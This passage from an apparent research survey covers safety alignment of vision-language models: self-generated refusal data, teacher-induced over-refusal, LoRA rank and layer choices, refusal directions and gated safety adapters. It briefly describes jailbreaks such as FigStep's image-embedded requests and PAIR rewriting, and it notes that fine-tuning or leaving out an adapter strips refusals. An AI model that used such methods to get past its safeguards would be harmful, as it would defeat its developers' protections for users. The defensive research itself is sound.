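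*ThinkSafe* (2026) uses much simpler guidance, an instruction that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. A separate safety classifier filters the responses, and the model trains with LoRA on those that pass. This assumes that the model retains knowledge of what is harmful from earlier training and that the instruction is enough to bring it out.

### An early test with images

When an image is present, LLaVA-1.5 answers many requests that it refuses as text alone. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to produce training data. The model answers a request with the image present, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it is, the model writes a caption covering what the request asks about and answers again with the caption in place of the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

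They applied this to the requests in VLGuard and kept the 232 new answers that replaced harmful ones. They added 150 of the model's other answers to preserve its general ability, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the mixture with LoRA at rank 128. On eight MM-SafetyBench scenarios, 81.4% of its answers were harmless, up from 32.1% before training. When they used GPT-4's answers to 232 VLGuard requests instead, 73.7% were harmless. The model trained on its own answers kept its original score of 1,727 points on a general image test, while the score of the one trained with GPT-4's answers fell to 1,680. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's answers differ too much from the model's own, so the two interfere with each other.

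The experiment is very small: one pass over 382 examples in batches of 128 takes only three gradient steps, so the gap may partly reflect how quickly each model started to learn. The self-check may also have missed many answers it should have flagged. It flagged only 232, although about 2,000 of VLGuard's training requests call for a refusal and Zong and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 complied with most such requests in the test set.

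### How a teacher's caution can carry over

*Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of mismatch also causes over-refusal. A model that imitates a teacher also learns the teacher's refusal boundary, the point at which the teacher starts refusing.

The supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest on average when the model produces each output as often as the teacher does. Suppose the teacher refuses 70% of some kind of borderline request, while the original model refuses 30%. The loss from the choice between refusing and answering is 0.95 at a refusal rate of 30% and reaches its minimum of 0.61 at 70%. Training therefore pushes the model towards refusing 70% of those requests, whether or not they are harmful.

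In tests on LLaVA-CoT, a vision-language model that reasons before it answers, training on teacher-written data changed the weights substantially and led to outputs that were much less probable under the original model. This is weak evidence for the argument, because the original model complied with most of the attacks and so would probably give refusals a low probability whoever wrote them.

A student doesn't always learn its teacher's caution. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a text-only teacher steered towards refusal declined nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its student did not over-refuse. The loss makes the student copy its teacher only on the outputs it trains on, so the choice of training examples matters as well as the choice of teacher.

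### Why one safety instruction is not enough

A model that complies with harmful requests can't produce safe training data without guidance. Yousaf and colleagues first tried an instruction like the one in ThinkSafe. The instruction cut LLaVA-CoT's attack success rate from 55.6% to zero when the harmful request was typed, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when the request was written in the image.

These two conditions are not fully comparable, because LLaVA-CoT does not use its usual image reasoning when there is no image. But two other models showed the same weakness on 100 FigStep requests. With the instruction, R1-OneVision complied with 25.3% of typed requests and 39.2% of those shown as images, while MiMo-VL-7B-RL complied with 2.0% and 21.0%. Even the best of five other instructions, one of which described the trick of hiding a harmful list in an image, left attack success at 22.9% for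 R1-OneVision and 25.2% for LLaVA-CoT.

Reasoning models add a further difficulty because, in trials on FigStep, guidance aimed at the reasoning did not reliably make the answer safe, and guidance aimed at the answer could leave the reasoning unsafe.

### Three calls to the same model

Self-Guided Safety Alignment (SGSA) therefore guides the reasoning and the answer separately. For each harmful training request, it calls the original model three times:

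1. The model receives the request with a short safety instruction and writes its first reasoning.
2. It receives the request and that reasoning, with a note that the reasoning does not consider safety adequately. It must rewrite the reasoning to explain why the request could be harmful and conclude that it should decline.
3. It receives the revised reasoning and writes a refusal of three or four sentences, which must refer to details of the image and offer a safe alternative. The program supplies the first words, picked at random from ten openings such as "I have to decline this request, as".

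The training example contains the original request, the revised reasoning and the refusal, but not the guidance. For harmless requests, the model writes its reasoning and answer without guidance.

The requests came from the Think-in-Safety dataset, which has 4,396 examples, or 4,055 after cleaning. Yousaf and colleagues trained on them with LoRA at rank 8 and α = 16, which gives a scaling factor of 2. They made one and a half passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, a twentieth of the LoRA rate in the VLGuard recipe. They used the same settings to train on VLGuard, MSR-Align and the original Think-in-Safety answers, so the comparison is mainly between datasets. But one learning rate may not suit all of them equally well.

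### Safer, but still too cautious

The table gives attack success on two sets of jailbreak attempts and over-refusal on two sets of harmless inputs, in percent. Lower is better in every column.

| Model and training data | FigStep | JailbreakV-28K Mini | Attack success, average | MMSafetyAware | MOSSBench | Over-refusal, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT, no safety training | 81.2 | 35.0 | 58.1 | 45.1 | 16.3 | 30.7 |
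| VLGuard | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 99.8 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| MSR-Align | 12.3 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 73.9 | 45.3 | 59.6 |
| Think-in-Safety | 5.2 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 82.0 | 61.3 | 71.7 |
| SGSA | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 57.5 | 54.3 | 55.9 |
| R1-OneVision, no safety training | 69.8 | 50.9 | 60.3 | 63.5 | 3.3 | 33.4 |
| VLGuard | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 93.5 | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| MSR-Align | 4.0 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 80.6 | 43.3 | 62.0 |
| Think-in-Safety | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 82.9 | 56.0 | 69.5 |
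| SGSA | 0.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 69.2 | 48.3 | 58.7 |

The paper's text gives LLaVA-CoT's over-refusal rate after training on VLGuard as 97.4%, but the two test results average 93.2%. Yousaf and colleagues do not mention adding ordinary examples to VLGuard, and leaving them out also caused heavy over-refusal in earlier experiments.

Of the four datasets, SGSA produces the lowest average over-refusal on both models, and its attack success rate is within about a percentage point of Think-in-Safety's. But training on SGSA still raises average over-refusal from 30.7% to 55.9% on LLaVA-CoT and from 33.4% to 58.7% on R1-OneVision. On MOSSBench, the over-refusal rate more than triples for LLaVA-CoT and rises from 3.3% to 48.3% for R1-OneVision.

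The average also combines two different kinds of test. MOSSBench contains requests that the model should answer. For MMSafetyAware, the researchers ask the model whether a sentence is safe given an image and tell it to start its answer with yes or no. Errors on that test are mostly wrong safety judgments, and LLaVA-CoT made them 45% of the time even before training. Most of SGSA's advantage over Think-in-Safety on LLaVA-CoT comes from this test, where the gap is 24.5 points.

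On MOSSBench, the gap is only 7.0 points for LLaVA-CoT and 7.7 for R1-OneVision. With 300 requests, the standard error of each gap is about 4 points if the two models' errors are independent, so the improvement is plausible but not firmly established. MSR-Align refused fewer MOSSBench requests than SGSA on both models, but it was less safe.

LLaVA-CoT refused fewer requests with SGSA than with Think-in-Safety when the picture contained an alarming but irrelevant object (48% against 66%) and when a sinister reading was possible but unlikely (43% against 56%). It refused more when the picture was meant to condemn the harm it showed (71.8% against 62.0%). The model apparently missed cues such as prohibition signs.

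Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the over-refusal. Across five such tests, LLaVA-CoT averaged 61.5% before training and 62.2% after SGSA. R1-OneVision scored highest after VLGuard training, at 66.0%, even though it then refused 77% of the harmless MOSSBench requests.

The safety gains also transferred unevenly. On BeaverTails-V, another set of harmful requests with images, SGSA reduced LLaVA-CoT's share of harmful answers from 61.8% to 30.0%, which is still high. The researchers did not test attacks that adapt to the trained model.

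### Which parts of the guidance matter?

Yousaf and colleagues trained LLaVA-CoT on data it had written itself with less guidance. Attack success is again the average percentage across the two jailbreak sets.

| Guidance for self-written data | Attack success | MMSafetyAware error |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.1 | 45.1 |
| No guidance | 51.4 | 48.5 |
| Safety instruction | 40.5 | 54.0 |
| Safety instruction and reasoning guide | 29.9 | 53.6 |
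| Full SGSA | 1.7 | 57.5 |

The guide for the final answer reduced attack success the most, by 28 points, but it worked only as part of the staged procedure. When the researchers combined the reasoning and answer guides in a single prompt, the trained model complied with 61.5% of FigStep requests, compared with 2.0% for full SGSA.

The first call also improves safety. In runs on a shared subset of 3,412 examples, removing it raised FigStep attack success from 9.6% to 28.8% and MMSafetyAware errors from 59.4% to 76.6%. Keeping the call but dropping its safety instruction raised them to 15.5% and 64.0%. The results can be unstable, since training on 16% fewer examples raised full SGSA's FigStep rate from 2.0% to 9.6%. The larger differences are convincing, but differences of a few points are inconclusive because each version was run only once.

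The *ThinkSafe* recipe may do better on images than the safety-instruction row suggests, because it filters out unsafe answers before training. Yousaf and colleagues do not report a version with such a filter.

### How much does the model decide for itself?

SGSA does not need reference answers. Some early trials gave the model a safe answer from an external model such as GPT-4o, or a short rationale based on that answer, but the final guides contain neither.

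The procedure applies only to requests already labeled harmful, and the guides give the model an instruction to decline and the opening words of its answer. The model therefore contributes the explanation and the wording but doesn't decide whether to refuse. In a sample of 250 harmful training requests, none of the final answers was unsafe, as expected, since the program starts each one with a refusal.

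The labels and requests came from Think-in-Safety, so the model can still use any shortcut in the wording of those requests. SGSA also does not teach the model exactly where refusal should begin. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) points out that ThinkSafe and similar methods for text address broad categories of harm, and that learning a boundary within a topic is a different problem.

SGSA causes less over-refusal than Think-in-Safety, though both refuse the harmful requests. This may be because self-written refusals disturb the model less, or mainly because the model's own unguided answers to the harmless examples preserve its normal behaviour on such requests. Combining Think-in-Safety's refusals with the model's own answers to harmless requests would separate the two explanations, but none of the ablations does this.

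Gou and colleagues' experiment comes closest. Both of their datasets included the model's own unchanged answers, and GPT-4's refusals still lowered general ability more than the self-written ones did. That favours the first explanation, but they did not measure over-refusal on risky-looking requests, and they trained for about three steps.

### Can threatening pictures make a model safer?

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, removed all refusals from the training data. They built on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset produces broadly harmful behaviour. One proposed cause is that a model adopts the character its training data imply. They reasoned that pictures of threats might imply a vigilant character, and that training on them would make a model more cautious in general.

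The researchers collected abstracts of papers on AI safety, and GPT-4o-mini turned them into descriptions of ominous scenes with details such as surveillance cameras and warning signs. An image generator produced 700 pictures. Each came with six neutral questions, such as "What is this environment typically used for?", and GPT-4o-mini wrote factual answers. A filter removed questions and answers that scored poorly for neutrality, clarity and consistency. The researchers then trained rank-128 LoRA adapters for five passes over the 4,200 pairs. The method uses no human-written refusals, but it is not self-alignment in the strict sense because another model wrote the answers.

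The table compares the results with VLGuard, in percent. Attack success is averaged over FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and SPA-VL. The refusal rates are for ordinary questions from MM-Vet, a test of general ability.

| Model | Attack success, no training | VLGuard | Threat images | Ordinary questions refused, VLGuard | Threat images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.8 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
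| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.1 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 10.8 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 48.5 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 13.3 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.7 | 24.0 | 23.8 | 12.7 | 1.8 |

The averages are almost equal, but VLGuard was safer on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, while training on the threat images did better on SPA-VL by 6 to 10 points. The VLGuard baseline may be weaker than it should be, because LLaVA-1.5-7B still complied with 8.8% of FigStep requests after VLGuard training, whereas Zong and colleagues found a refusal phrase in every answer. The low refusal rates are encouraging, but MM-Vet does not focus on harmless requests that look risky, which usually cause over-refusal.

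### Other explanations for the effect

The drop in attack success is large and appeared in six models. It is surprising because LLaVA's original training on ordinary questions about images made chat models less safe. The new data must differ from the original data in some way that explains the drop, but that difference isn't necessarily the threats.

The model may have learned to describe pictures instead of acting on them, since most of the training questions ask what a scene contains, means or is for. A model with this habit might describe the list in a FigStep image rather than complete it, and the test would count that as safe. Yang and colleagues report that the trained models explain risks and suggest alternatives, and that their answers scored higher for politeness and helpfulness than those of VLGuard models. The paper does not give the share of harmful requests that the trained models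 refused.

GPT-4o-mini's answers could also be responsible. When the researchers repeated the process on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 60 images per version, the success rate of FigStep attacks fell from 35.6% to 12.0% with GPT-4o-mini, but only to between 22% and 29% with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Gemini 3 Pro. They attribute the difference to GPT-4o-mini's clearer descriptions of threats, which produced more consistent images. But each model also wrote the answers in its version, and the researchers suggest that concise answers helped the trained model give short refusals.

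Visual style made hardly any difference. Training on 50 images in any one of 12 styles gave attack success rates between 11.2% and 13.7%. The researchers conclude that the images' content matters and their appearance does not, but the results would look the same if content did not matter either.

They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's hidden states down into many features. One feature, associated with words such as "warning" and "refuse", became more active after training. Adding it to the original model lowered attack success by 18 points, and removing it from the trained model raised attack success by 14. This is good evidence that the training strengthened something related to caution. It doesn't show that the threatening pictures were the cause, since any training that increased refusals might strengthen the same feature.

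The experiments do not include a run that keeps the same questions and answering model but uses pictures of harmless places, such as kitchens or parks. If attack success fell as much in that run, the self-fulfilling hypothesis would not be needed to explain the drop.

### Self-generated data for accuracy

Some methods train a model on its own outputs for purposes other than safety. In *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-1.5 answer each question twice, once with the original image and once with a distorted copy. They treated the first answer as preferred and the second as rejected, and discarded pairs with identical answers. DPO with LoRA at rank 1,024 on about 8,000 pairs raised the 7B model's MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 37.2.

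This method teaches the model to rely on what a clear image shows. The experiments did not test safety, and there is no reason to expect the method to improve it. If the model complies with a harmful request, the preferred answer is a harmful one based on a clearer image.

The two answers in a self-generated safety pair have to differ in how the model handles the request. Wang and colleagues built such pairs for text after training Qwen3 on its guided answers. They sampled several answers to each prompt and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. The preferred answer was a refusal for a harmful prompt and a helpful reply for a harmless one.

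## What rank does safety need, in which layers, and when should the adapter act?

Besides choosing the training data, a developer has to decide how large the adapter should be, which layers it should change and whether it should always be active. If refusing harmful requests requires a change in only a few directions of a model's weights, a very small adapter could make that change and leave nearly everything else alone. Experiments on text-only reasoning models support this idea, but the evidence from vision-language models is less direct. Even a tiny update can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

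### Why refusal might need only a few directions

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, took research on hidden states and similar findings about weights as a sign that a low-rank update could be enough for safety. In the hidden-state research, subtracting a model's average hidden state for harmless requests that it answers from its average for harmful requests that it refuses gives a single direction. Suppressing this direction makes the model stop refusing, and strengthening it makes the model refuse more.

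Full fine-tuning makes a much broader change. They measured its updates to a 14B model by their stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value. Unlike ordinary rank, stable rank gives little weight to small singular values. An update with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of only 1.03. Full fine-tuning for safety produced updates with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that many of the directions in these updates did nothing for safety and interfered with reasoning.

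### Rank 1 and the safety tax

The safety tax is the loss of reasoning ability caused by safety fine-tuning. To see whether LoRA could avoid it, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three text-only reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The training data paired harmful requests with refusals, each preceded by a one-sentence thought that the model should not answer. They ran full fine-tuning for five passes over the data. For LoRA, they ran ten passes and used rank 1 adapters only in the feed-forward blocks. After every pass, they measured safety on 310 harmful questions, with Llama Guard as the judge, and accuracy on competition mathematics, science and programming.

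Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but clearly less accurate. LoRA reached similar safety and kept accuracy close to that of the original models. The 14B model became slightly less accurate on programming and the 8B model on mathematics, while the 7B model improved. Higher ranks brought no benefit. On the 14B model, rank 1 gave the best balance of safety and accuracy in mathematics and nearly the best in science.

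The comparison probably exaggerates LoRA's advantage, because every run used a learning rate of 0.00005, and full fine-tuning usually needs a much lower rate than LoRA. Liu, Wang and Zhang found that a lower rate preserved more of other abilities, so it might also have preserved more of the fully fine-tuned models' reasoning here.

Over-refusal may also account for some of the safety tax. The standard programming test starts each answer with a sentence that introduces a script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this sentence, partly because it forced the fully fine-tuned model to write code when it would otherwise often have refused. A model that refuses a programming problem scores zero on it, even if it could have solved it. The safety tests contained only harmful requests, so they do not show how often the LoRA models refused harmless requests that look risky. The study also left out jailbreaks.

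### Up-projections and middle layers

Each feed-forward block has three matrices. The up-projection and the gate projection each expand a token's list of numbers, the block multiplies the two results entry by entry, and the down-projection shrinks the product to the original length. In the 14B model, rank-1 adapters on the up-projections alone did about as well as adapters on all three matrices, and better on programming. Adapters on only the gate projections or only the down-projections did worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave the reason to future work.

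They then adapted the up-projections in just 16 of the model's 48 layers. Layers 17 to 32 did as well as all 48 on mathematics and science and slightly worse on programming. Layers 5 to 20 and 25 to 40 were clearly worse. In a 7B model like the language part of LLaVA-1.5, adapting 16 up-projections at rank 1 would mean training

16 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 241,664

numbers, or about one for every 29,000 weights. The result for middle layers fits the finding by Lee and colleagues that freezing layers 6 to 14 during vision training preserved some of a model's safety. But the layer test covered only one model.

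A developer can also restrict the directions of an update. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried removing the part of a rank-4 safety update that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of the original weights:

ΔW′ = λ (I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

The columns of U and V are the strongest output and input directions, and I is the identity matrix. With λ = 1, the models became less safe, so part of the safety update lay in those directions. Scaling up the rest of the update by at most a quarter made up for the lost safety. The resulting models did better than plain LoRA on mathematics and science, but results on programming were mixed.

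### How spare rank could do damage

Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a model that consists of a single matrix W to explain when LoRA should work. The model starts with weights Θ_base, which perfectly solve a base task that represents reasoning. It is then trained on a new task that represents safety, whose ideal weights are Θ_new. The two tasks use separate input directions, but the new task's inputs contain a little random noise in the base task's directions.

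In full fine-tuning, this noise passes through the base weights and adds errors to the output. Training removes these errors by removing the base weights, so at convergence W equals Θ_new and the model has completely lost the base task.

LoRA has only r directions to work with. If the new task needs more than that, LoRA can't learn it fully. If the new task needs fewer, the spare directions go towards reducing the noise, which they do by erasing the strongest parts of the base weights. Apart from negligible terms, the damage is limited by

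base loss ≤ C × (r − r_new) / (stable rank of Θ_base)

where r_new is the rank of Θ_new and C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Suppose the new task needs one direction and the base task is spread evenly over 100. At rank 8, LoRA has seven spare directions and the base loss is 7% of C. At rank 1 it has none, and the base task is unharmed. If the base task used only ten directions, rank 8 would do ten times as much damage, or 70% of C.

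This would explain the experiments if refusal takes very few directions and reasoning takes many. However, the theory describes training that has fully converged. In the same equations, the model learns the new task at a rate proportional to the variance of the task's signal, and the base weights shrink at a rate proportional to the variance of the noise. If the signal is ten times as large as the noise, its variance is a hundred times as large, and full fine-tuning that stops after learning 99% of the new weights removes less than 5% of the base weights. Stopping early can therefore prevent the same damage that a low rank prevents. Safety fine-tuning of vision-language models often takes fewer than 200 steps, so the damage the theory predicts may not have time to occur.

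### What this implies for vision-language models

The theory predicts that LoRA protects an ability less well if the ability uses fewer directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman checked this with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and measured its usefulness on three short language-understanding tests. LoRA no longer offered a good balance between safety and usefulness. They suggest that following instructions takes fewer directions than reasoning. This is plausible, but they did not measure how many directions either ability uses, and a single small model could have behaved differently for other reasons.

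The result matters for vision-language models because most of them are also instruction-tuned without long reasoning, and researchers have trained their safety adapters at ranks from 8 to 256. If refusal needs only one direction, nearly all of that rank is unnecessary. Yet the predicted damage is hard to find in published results. LLaVA-CoT kept its general accuracy after rank-8 training on its own refusals, and LLaVA-1.5 kept its accuracy after VLGuard training with either LoRA or full fine-tuning.

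The most common harm in these models is over-refusal, which the theory doesn't cover. A low rank offers no obvious protection against it, because an update needs only a single direction to move every input towards refusal, making the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. Training one model on the same safety data at ranks 1, 8 and 128 and measuring accuracy and over-refusal would show whether rank matters.

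### Refusal directions from text also work on images

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction calculated from text alone would also affect a model's response to images. They did no training. While the model ran, they changed a hidden state h to

h′ = h + α (h · d) d

where d is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. This pushes the state further towards refusal or acceptance, whichever way it already leans. It is the same as adding the rank-1 matrix α d dᵀ to the identity and multiplying h by the result, so it is close to what a rank-1 adapter could do.

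Three models were asked to caption safe and unsafe images. In most layers, the change made the models refuse more of the unsafe images than of the safe ones. But in layer 10 of Gemma 3, it made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe images. Images had moved the hidden states along the refusal direction regardless of what they showed.

To correct this, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for randomly coloured images, which contain no scene. They then pushed a state only if the remainder leaned towards refusal. They also used text and the coloured images to choose a layer for each model. The table shows the percentage of images refused.

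| Model | Unsafe images, before | Unsafe images, after | Safe images, before | Safe images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images. The direction also transferred to video, raising refusals of unsafe requests from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5. General accuracy stayed the same in four of the five models, but Qwen3.5 fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images.

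These results are good evidence that text and images share a refusal direction. They also show why a single direction isn't enough for good safety training. The direction controls whether the model refuses, but the model still has to place harmful and harmless images at different points along it.

### Moving harmful inputs past the refusal boundary

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *MMALIGNER*. They first confirmed that the direction, which they found in text, causes refusals. When they pushed the hidden states of harmless image-and-text inputs along it, four models refused 68% to 92% of the inputs. The models refused at most 8% after pushes of the same size in the opposite direction, and at most 18% after pushes in a perpendicular direction.

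They also estimated how far along the direction a harmless input has to move before the model refuses it, and took the median over 20 inputs as the refusal boundary τ. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of harmful text requests passed the text boundary, but only 42.6% of matching requests with images passed the image boundary. In LLaVA-1.5, the shares were 31.9% and zero. This gives a more precise version of the representation-gap explanation, in which the refusal mechanism survives but harmful inputs with images fail to trigger it.

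Training then moves those inputs. Let s be an input's position along the refusal direction, measured from the average harmless input, and let δ = s − τ be its distance past the boundary. For harmful inputs, the loss is

0.5 log(1 + e^(−δ)) + 0.05 max(0, δ)²

The first term moves the input past the boundary, and the second stops it from going too far. Their sum is lowest at δ ≈ 1.2, slightly past the boundary. In alternate steps, a separate loss for harmless inputs keeps their hidden states close to the original ones. The training uses no target answers, so the model can't learn to imitate a particular refusal.

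MMAligner's loss measures the hidden state at a single layer, the one where harmless text and refused harmful text differ most. This was layer 23 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 30 of 40 in Llama 3.2 Vision, later than the middle layers that worked best for Xue and Mirzasoleiman. The two results do not conflict, because training can achieve the desired hidden state by changing weights in that layer or earlier ones.

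Training with LoRA on 200 pairs of examples from MM-SafetyBench raised refusals of the remaining harmful requests from 25–61% to at least 99% in all four models. Supervised fine-tuning on the same amount of data reached 37–84%. On SaLAD, a set of everyday risks not used in training, refusals rose from 24% to 75%. Average accuracy on MMBench, a general image test, fell by about one point. Halving the weight of the loss's second term left the refusal rate unchanged but lowered the MMBench score from 70.7 to 63.8, so pushing inputs further than necessary seems to harm other abilities.

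The refusal rates overstate how often the models decline, because the judge, GPT-4o mini, was instructed to count an answer as a refusal if it only described the image. For example, when asked how to install hidden cameras, the trained LLaVA-NeXT described a security camera on a wall. The trained models refused at most 3.3% of ordinary harmless inputs, but those inputs do not test how the models would treat harmless requests that look risky, such as those in MOSSBench.

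### Training only selected rows

An adapter can also be restricted to certain neurons, meaning individual entries in the expanded list inside a feed-forward block. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Anchor for All*, scored each neuron by how active it was and how strongly it could affect the block's output. In every layer, they listed the top-scoring 10% separately for harmful images, harmful text and harmless inputs. They kept a neuron if it was on both harmful lists but not the harmless one, and if this held in English and at least one of five other languages.

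They then trained a rank-8 adapter on English safety data with the update

ΔW = (M ⊙ B) A

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The mask M has ones in the rows of the selected neurons and zeros elsewhere. Each row of B controls one output of the matrix, so a row of zeros leaves that output unchanged. In the earlier example with B = (0.5, 0, −0.5)ᵀ, a mask that keeps only the first row gives (0.5, 0, 0)ᵀ, and the third output stays as it was. The mask reduces the number of outputs that can change but does not lower the rank below 8 unless it leaves fewer than eight rows.

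The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over ten languages, for requests whose harm is mainly in the image and for requests whose harm is mainly in the text.

| Training | Gemma 3 4B, image | Gemma, text | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, image | Llama, text | Qwen3-VL-8B, image | Qwen, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 29.3 | 23.6 | 16.2 | 30.7 | 19.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 8.1 | 6.9 | 13.5 | 7.1 | 17.7 | 9.3 |
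| Plain LoRA | 11.4 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 6.1 | 14.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 17.7 | 14.5 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 19.3 | 12.4 |
| Selected neurons | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 |

Training the selected neurons gave the lowest rate in every column and updated only 0.03% of the parameters, compared with 0.11% to 0.16% for plain LoRA. But random neurons also worked fairly well, achieving 49% to 63% of the selected neurons' reduction for harmful images. Much of the benefit therefore comes from safety training on almost any small set of neurons, and careful selection provides the rest. The learning rates, such as 0.0021 for Gemma, also look tuned for the masked adapter. If plain LoRA used the same rates, ones that suit it better might narrow the gap.

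Masking preserved Gemma's ability to solve mathematics problems in several languages, which the other methods damaged. Its accuracy was 56.8% before training, 46.3% after full fine-tuning, 47.9% after plain LoRA and 56.0% with the mask. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose with all three methods. The mask did not reduce over-refusal. Of 218 ordinary requests, Gemma refused 4 before training, 16 after plain LoRA and 20 with the mask.

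### An adapter that switches on during an answer

Another way to limit side effects is to leave the adapter off until the model starts to write something harmful. Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, add a gate g to the LoRA formula:

W + g (α/r) BA

SafeRI's gate g is either 0 or 1. When g is 0, the layer uses only the frozen weights, and the model behaves exactly like the original. When g is 1, the adapter is active. A gate could also take values in between, so that the size of the correction depends on the estimated risk.

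A detector with about 8,000 parameters in the 9B model controls the gate. Before each new token, the detector reads the last hidden state and estimates the probability that the answer is about to become unsafe. If the estimate is above 0.8, the gate opens for the next eight tokens, and each further estimate above 0.8 restarts the count. By then the model has already calculated the current token's probabilities, so the adapter can only take effect from the next token.

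The training data come from SPA-VL. Other language models found the point where each unsafe answer was about to turn harmful and replaced everything after it with a short transition, such as "I should stop here", and a safe continuation. The detector learned to recognise that point, and the adapter, at rank 16 in the middle five layers, learned to write the transition and continuation.

The table compares SafeRI with DPO and with the same adapter always on. Safety is the average score on five tests, including XSTest and MSSBench, which also penalise needless refusals. General ability is the average on three image tests.

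| Version | Qwen3.5-9B, safety | Qwen3.5-9B, general | Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, safety | Llama, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6 | 67.9 | 83.5 | 59.5 |
| SafeRI | 88.9 | 67.6 | 84.3 | 58.9 |
| Adapter always on | 89.4 | 60.4 | 85.6 | 54.8 |
| DPO | 88.9 | 45.0 | 86.7 | 45.8 |

SafeRI kept nearly all of the models' general ability but made them only slightly safer. Some tests left little room for improvement, since the original Qwen model already handled 99.6% of AdvBench requests safely. On XSTest, the gated Qwen model matched the original at 90.5%, while the version with the adapter always on fell to 81.3%. On MSSBench, the always-on version did better, scoring 66.1% compared with 56.9% for SafeRI.

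The large losses in the other two versions do not show that a permanent safety adapter must be harmful. This adapter was trained only to interrupt answers that were turning unsafe, not to stay on during ordinary ones. A permanent adapter would normally train on ordinary examples too. The DPO result also looks unusually poor, since DPO on SPA-VL lowered LLaVA-1.5's general accuracy by only two points in the original study.

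The adapter's position mattered less than in the text-only experiments. In Qwen3.5-9B, adapting either the middle five layers or the last five raised the safety score by 2.3 points, and adapting the first five raised it by 1.7.

### When the detector is wrong

If the detector misses an unsafe answer, the gate stays closed and the user gets the original model's answer. Ma and colleagues tested the detector on pairs of answer openings to the same XSTest prompts, one safe and one agreeing to help. It caught 92% of the unsafe openings. Of its warnings, 88.5% were correct, which means that, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe openings, it gave false warnings on about 12% of the safe ones.

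A false warning during a refusal does little harm, and the safe openings in this test were refusals or redirections. During an ordinary answer, a false warning could make the model stop and apologise for no reason. The small drop in general scores suggests that this was uncommon in Qwen3.5-9B. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the XSTest score fell from 89.6% to 85.5%, so the gate did not always prevent the usual side effects.

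The results depend heavily on the threshold. On an average of five safety and general tests, the adapted Qwen3.5-9B scored slightly below the original model at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, 1.5 points above it at 0.8, and 0.9 points above it at 0.9. The researchers chose 0.8 using tests that also appear in their main results, so the gain on new data may be smaller. Surprisingly, extending the gate's window from eight tokens to twelve lowered the safety score to that of the original model, although a longer correction should, if anything, be safer.

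SafeRI gave almost no protection against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request. Given ten attempts, the attack succeeded on about a quarter of the requests, with or without SafeRI. SafeRI may have failed to detect the attacks, or its adapter may have switched on but failed to redirect the answers.

Developers also can't merge a gated adapter into the model's weights, as they can with an ordinary LoRA adapter. On 20 harmful requests, SafeRI took an average of 8.9 seconds per answer, compared with 7.5 for the original model, even though its answers were shorter. Because the frozen weights never change, anyone with a copy of the model can restore its original behaviour by leaving the adapter out.

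## Can later fine-tuning undo the safety training?

Later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful, much as adding vision to a chat model weakens its safety training. Fine-tuning on harmful data about one narrow topic can do more damage, even if it trains only a LoRA adapter. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also deliberately remove its refusals by training it on harmful answers. Several defences limit the damage with little extra effort, but their main tests used only text.

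### Losing safety by accident

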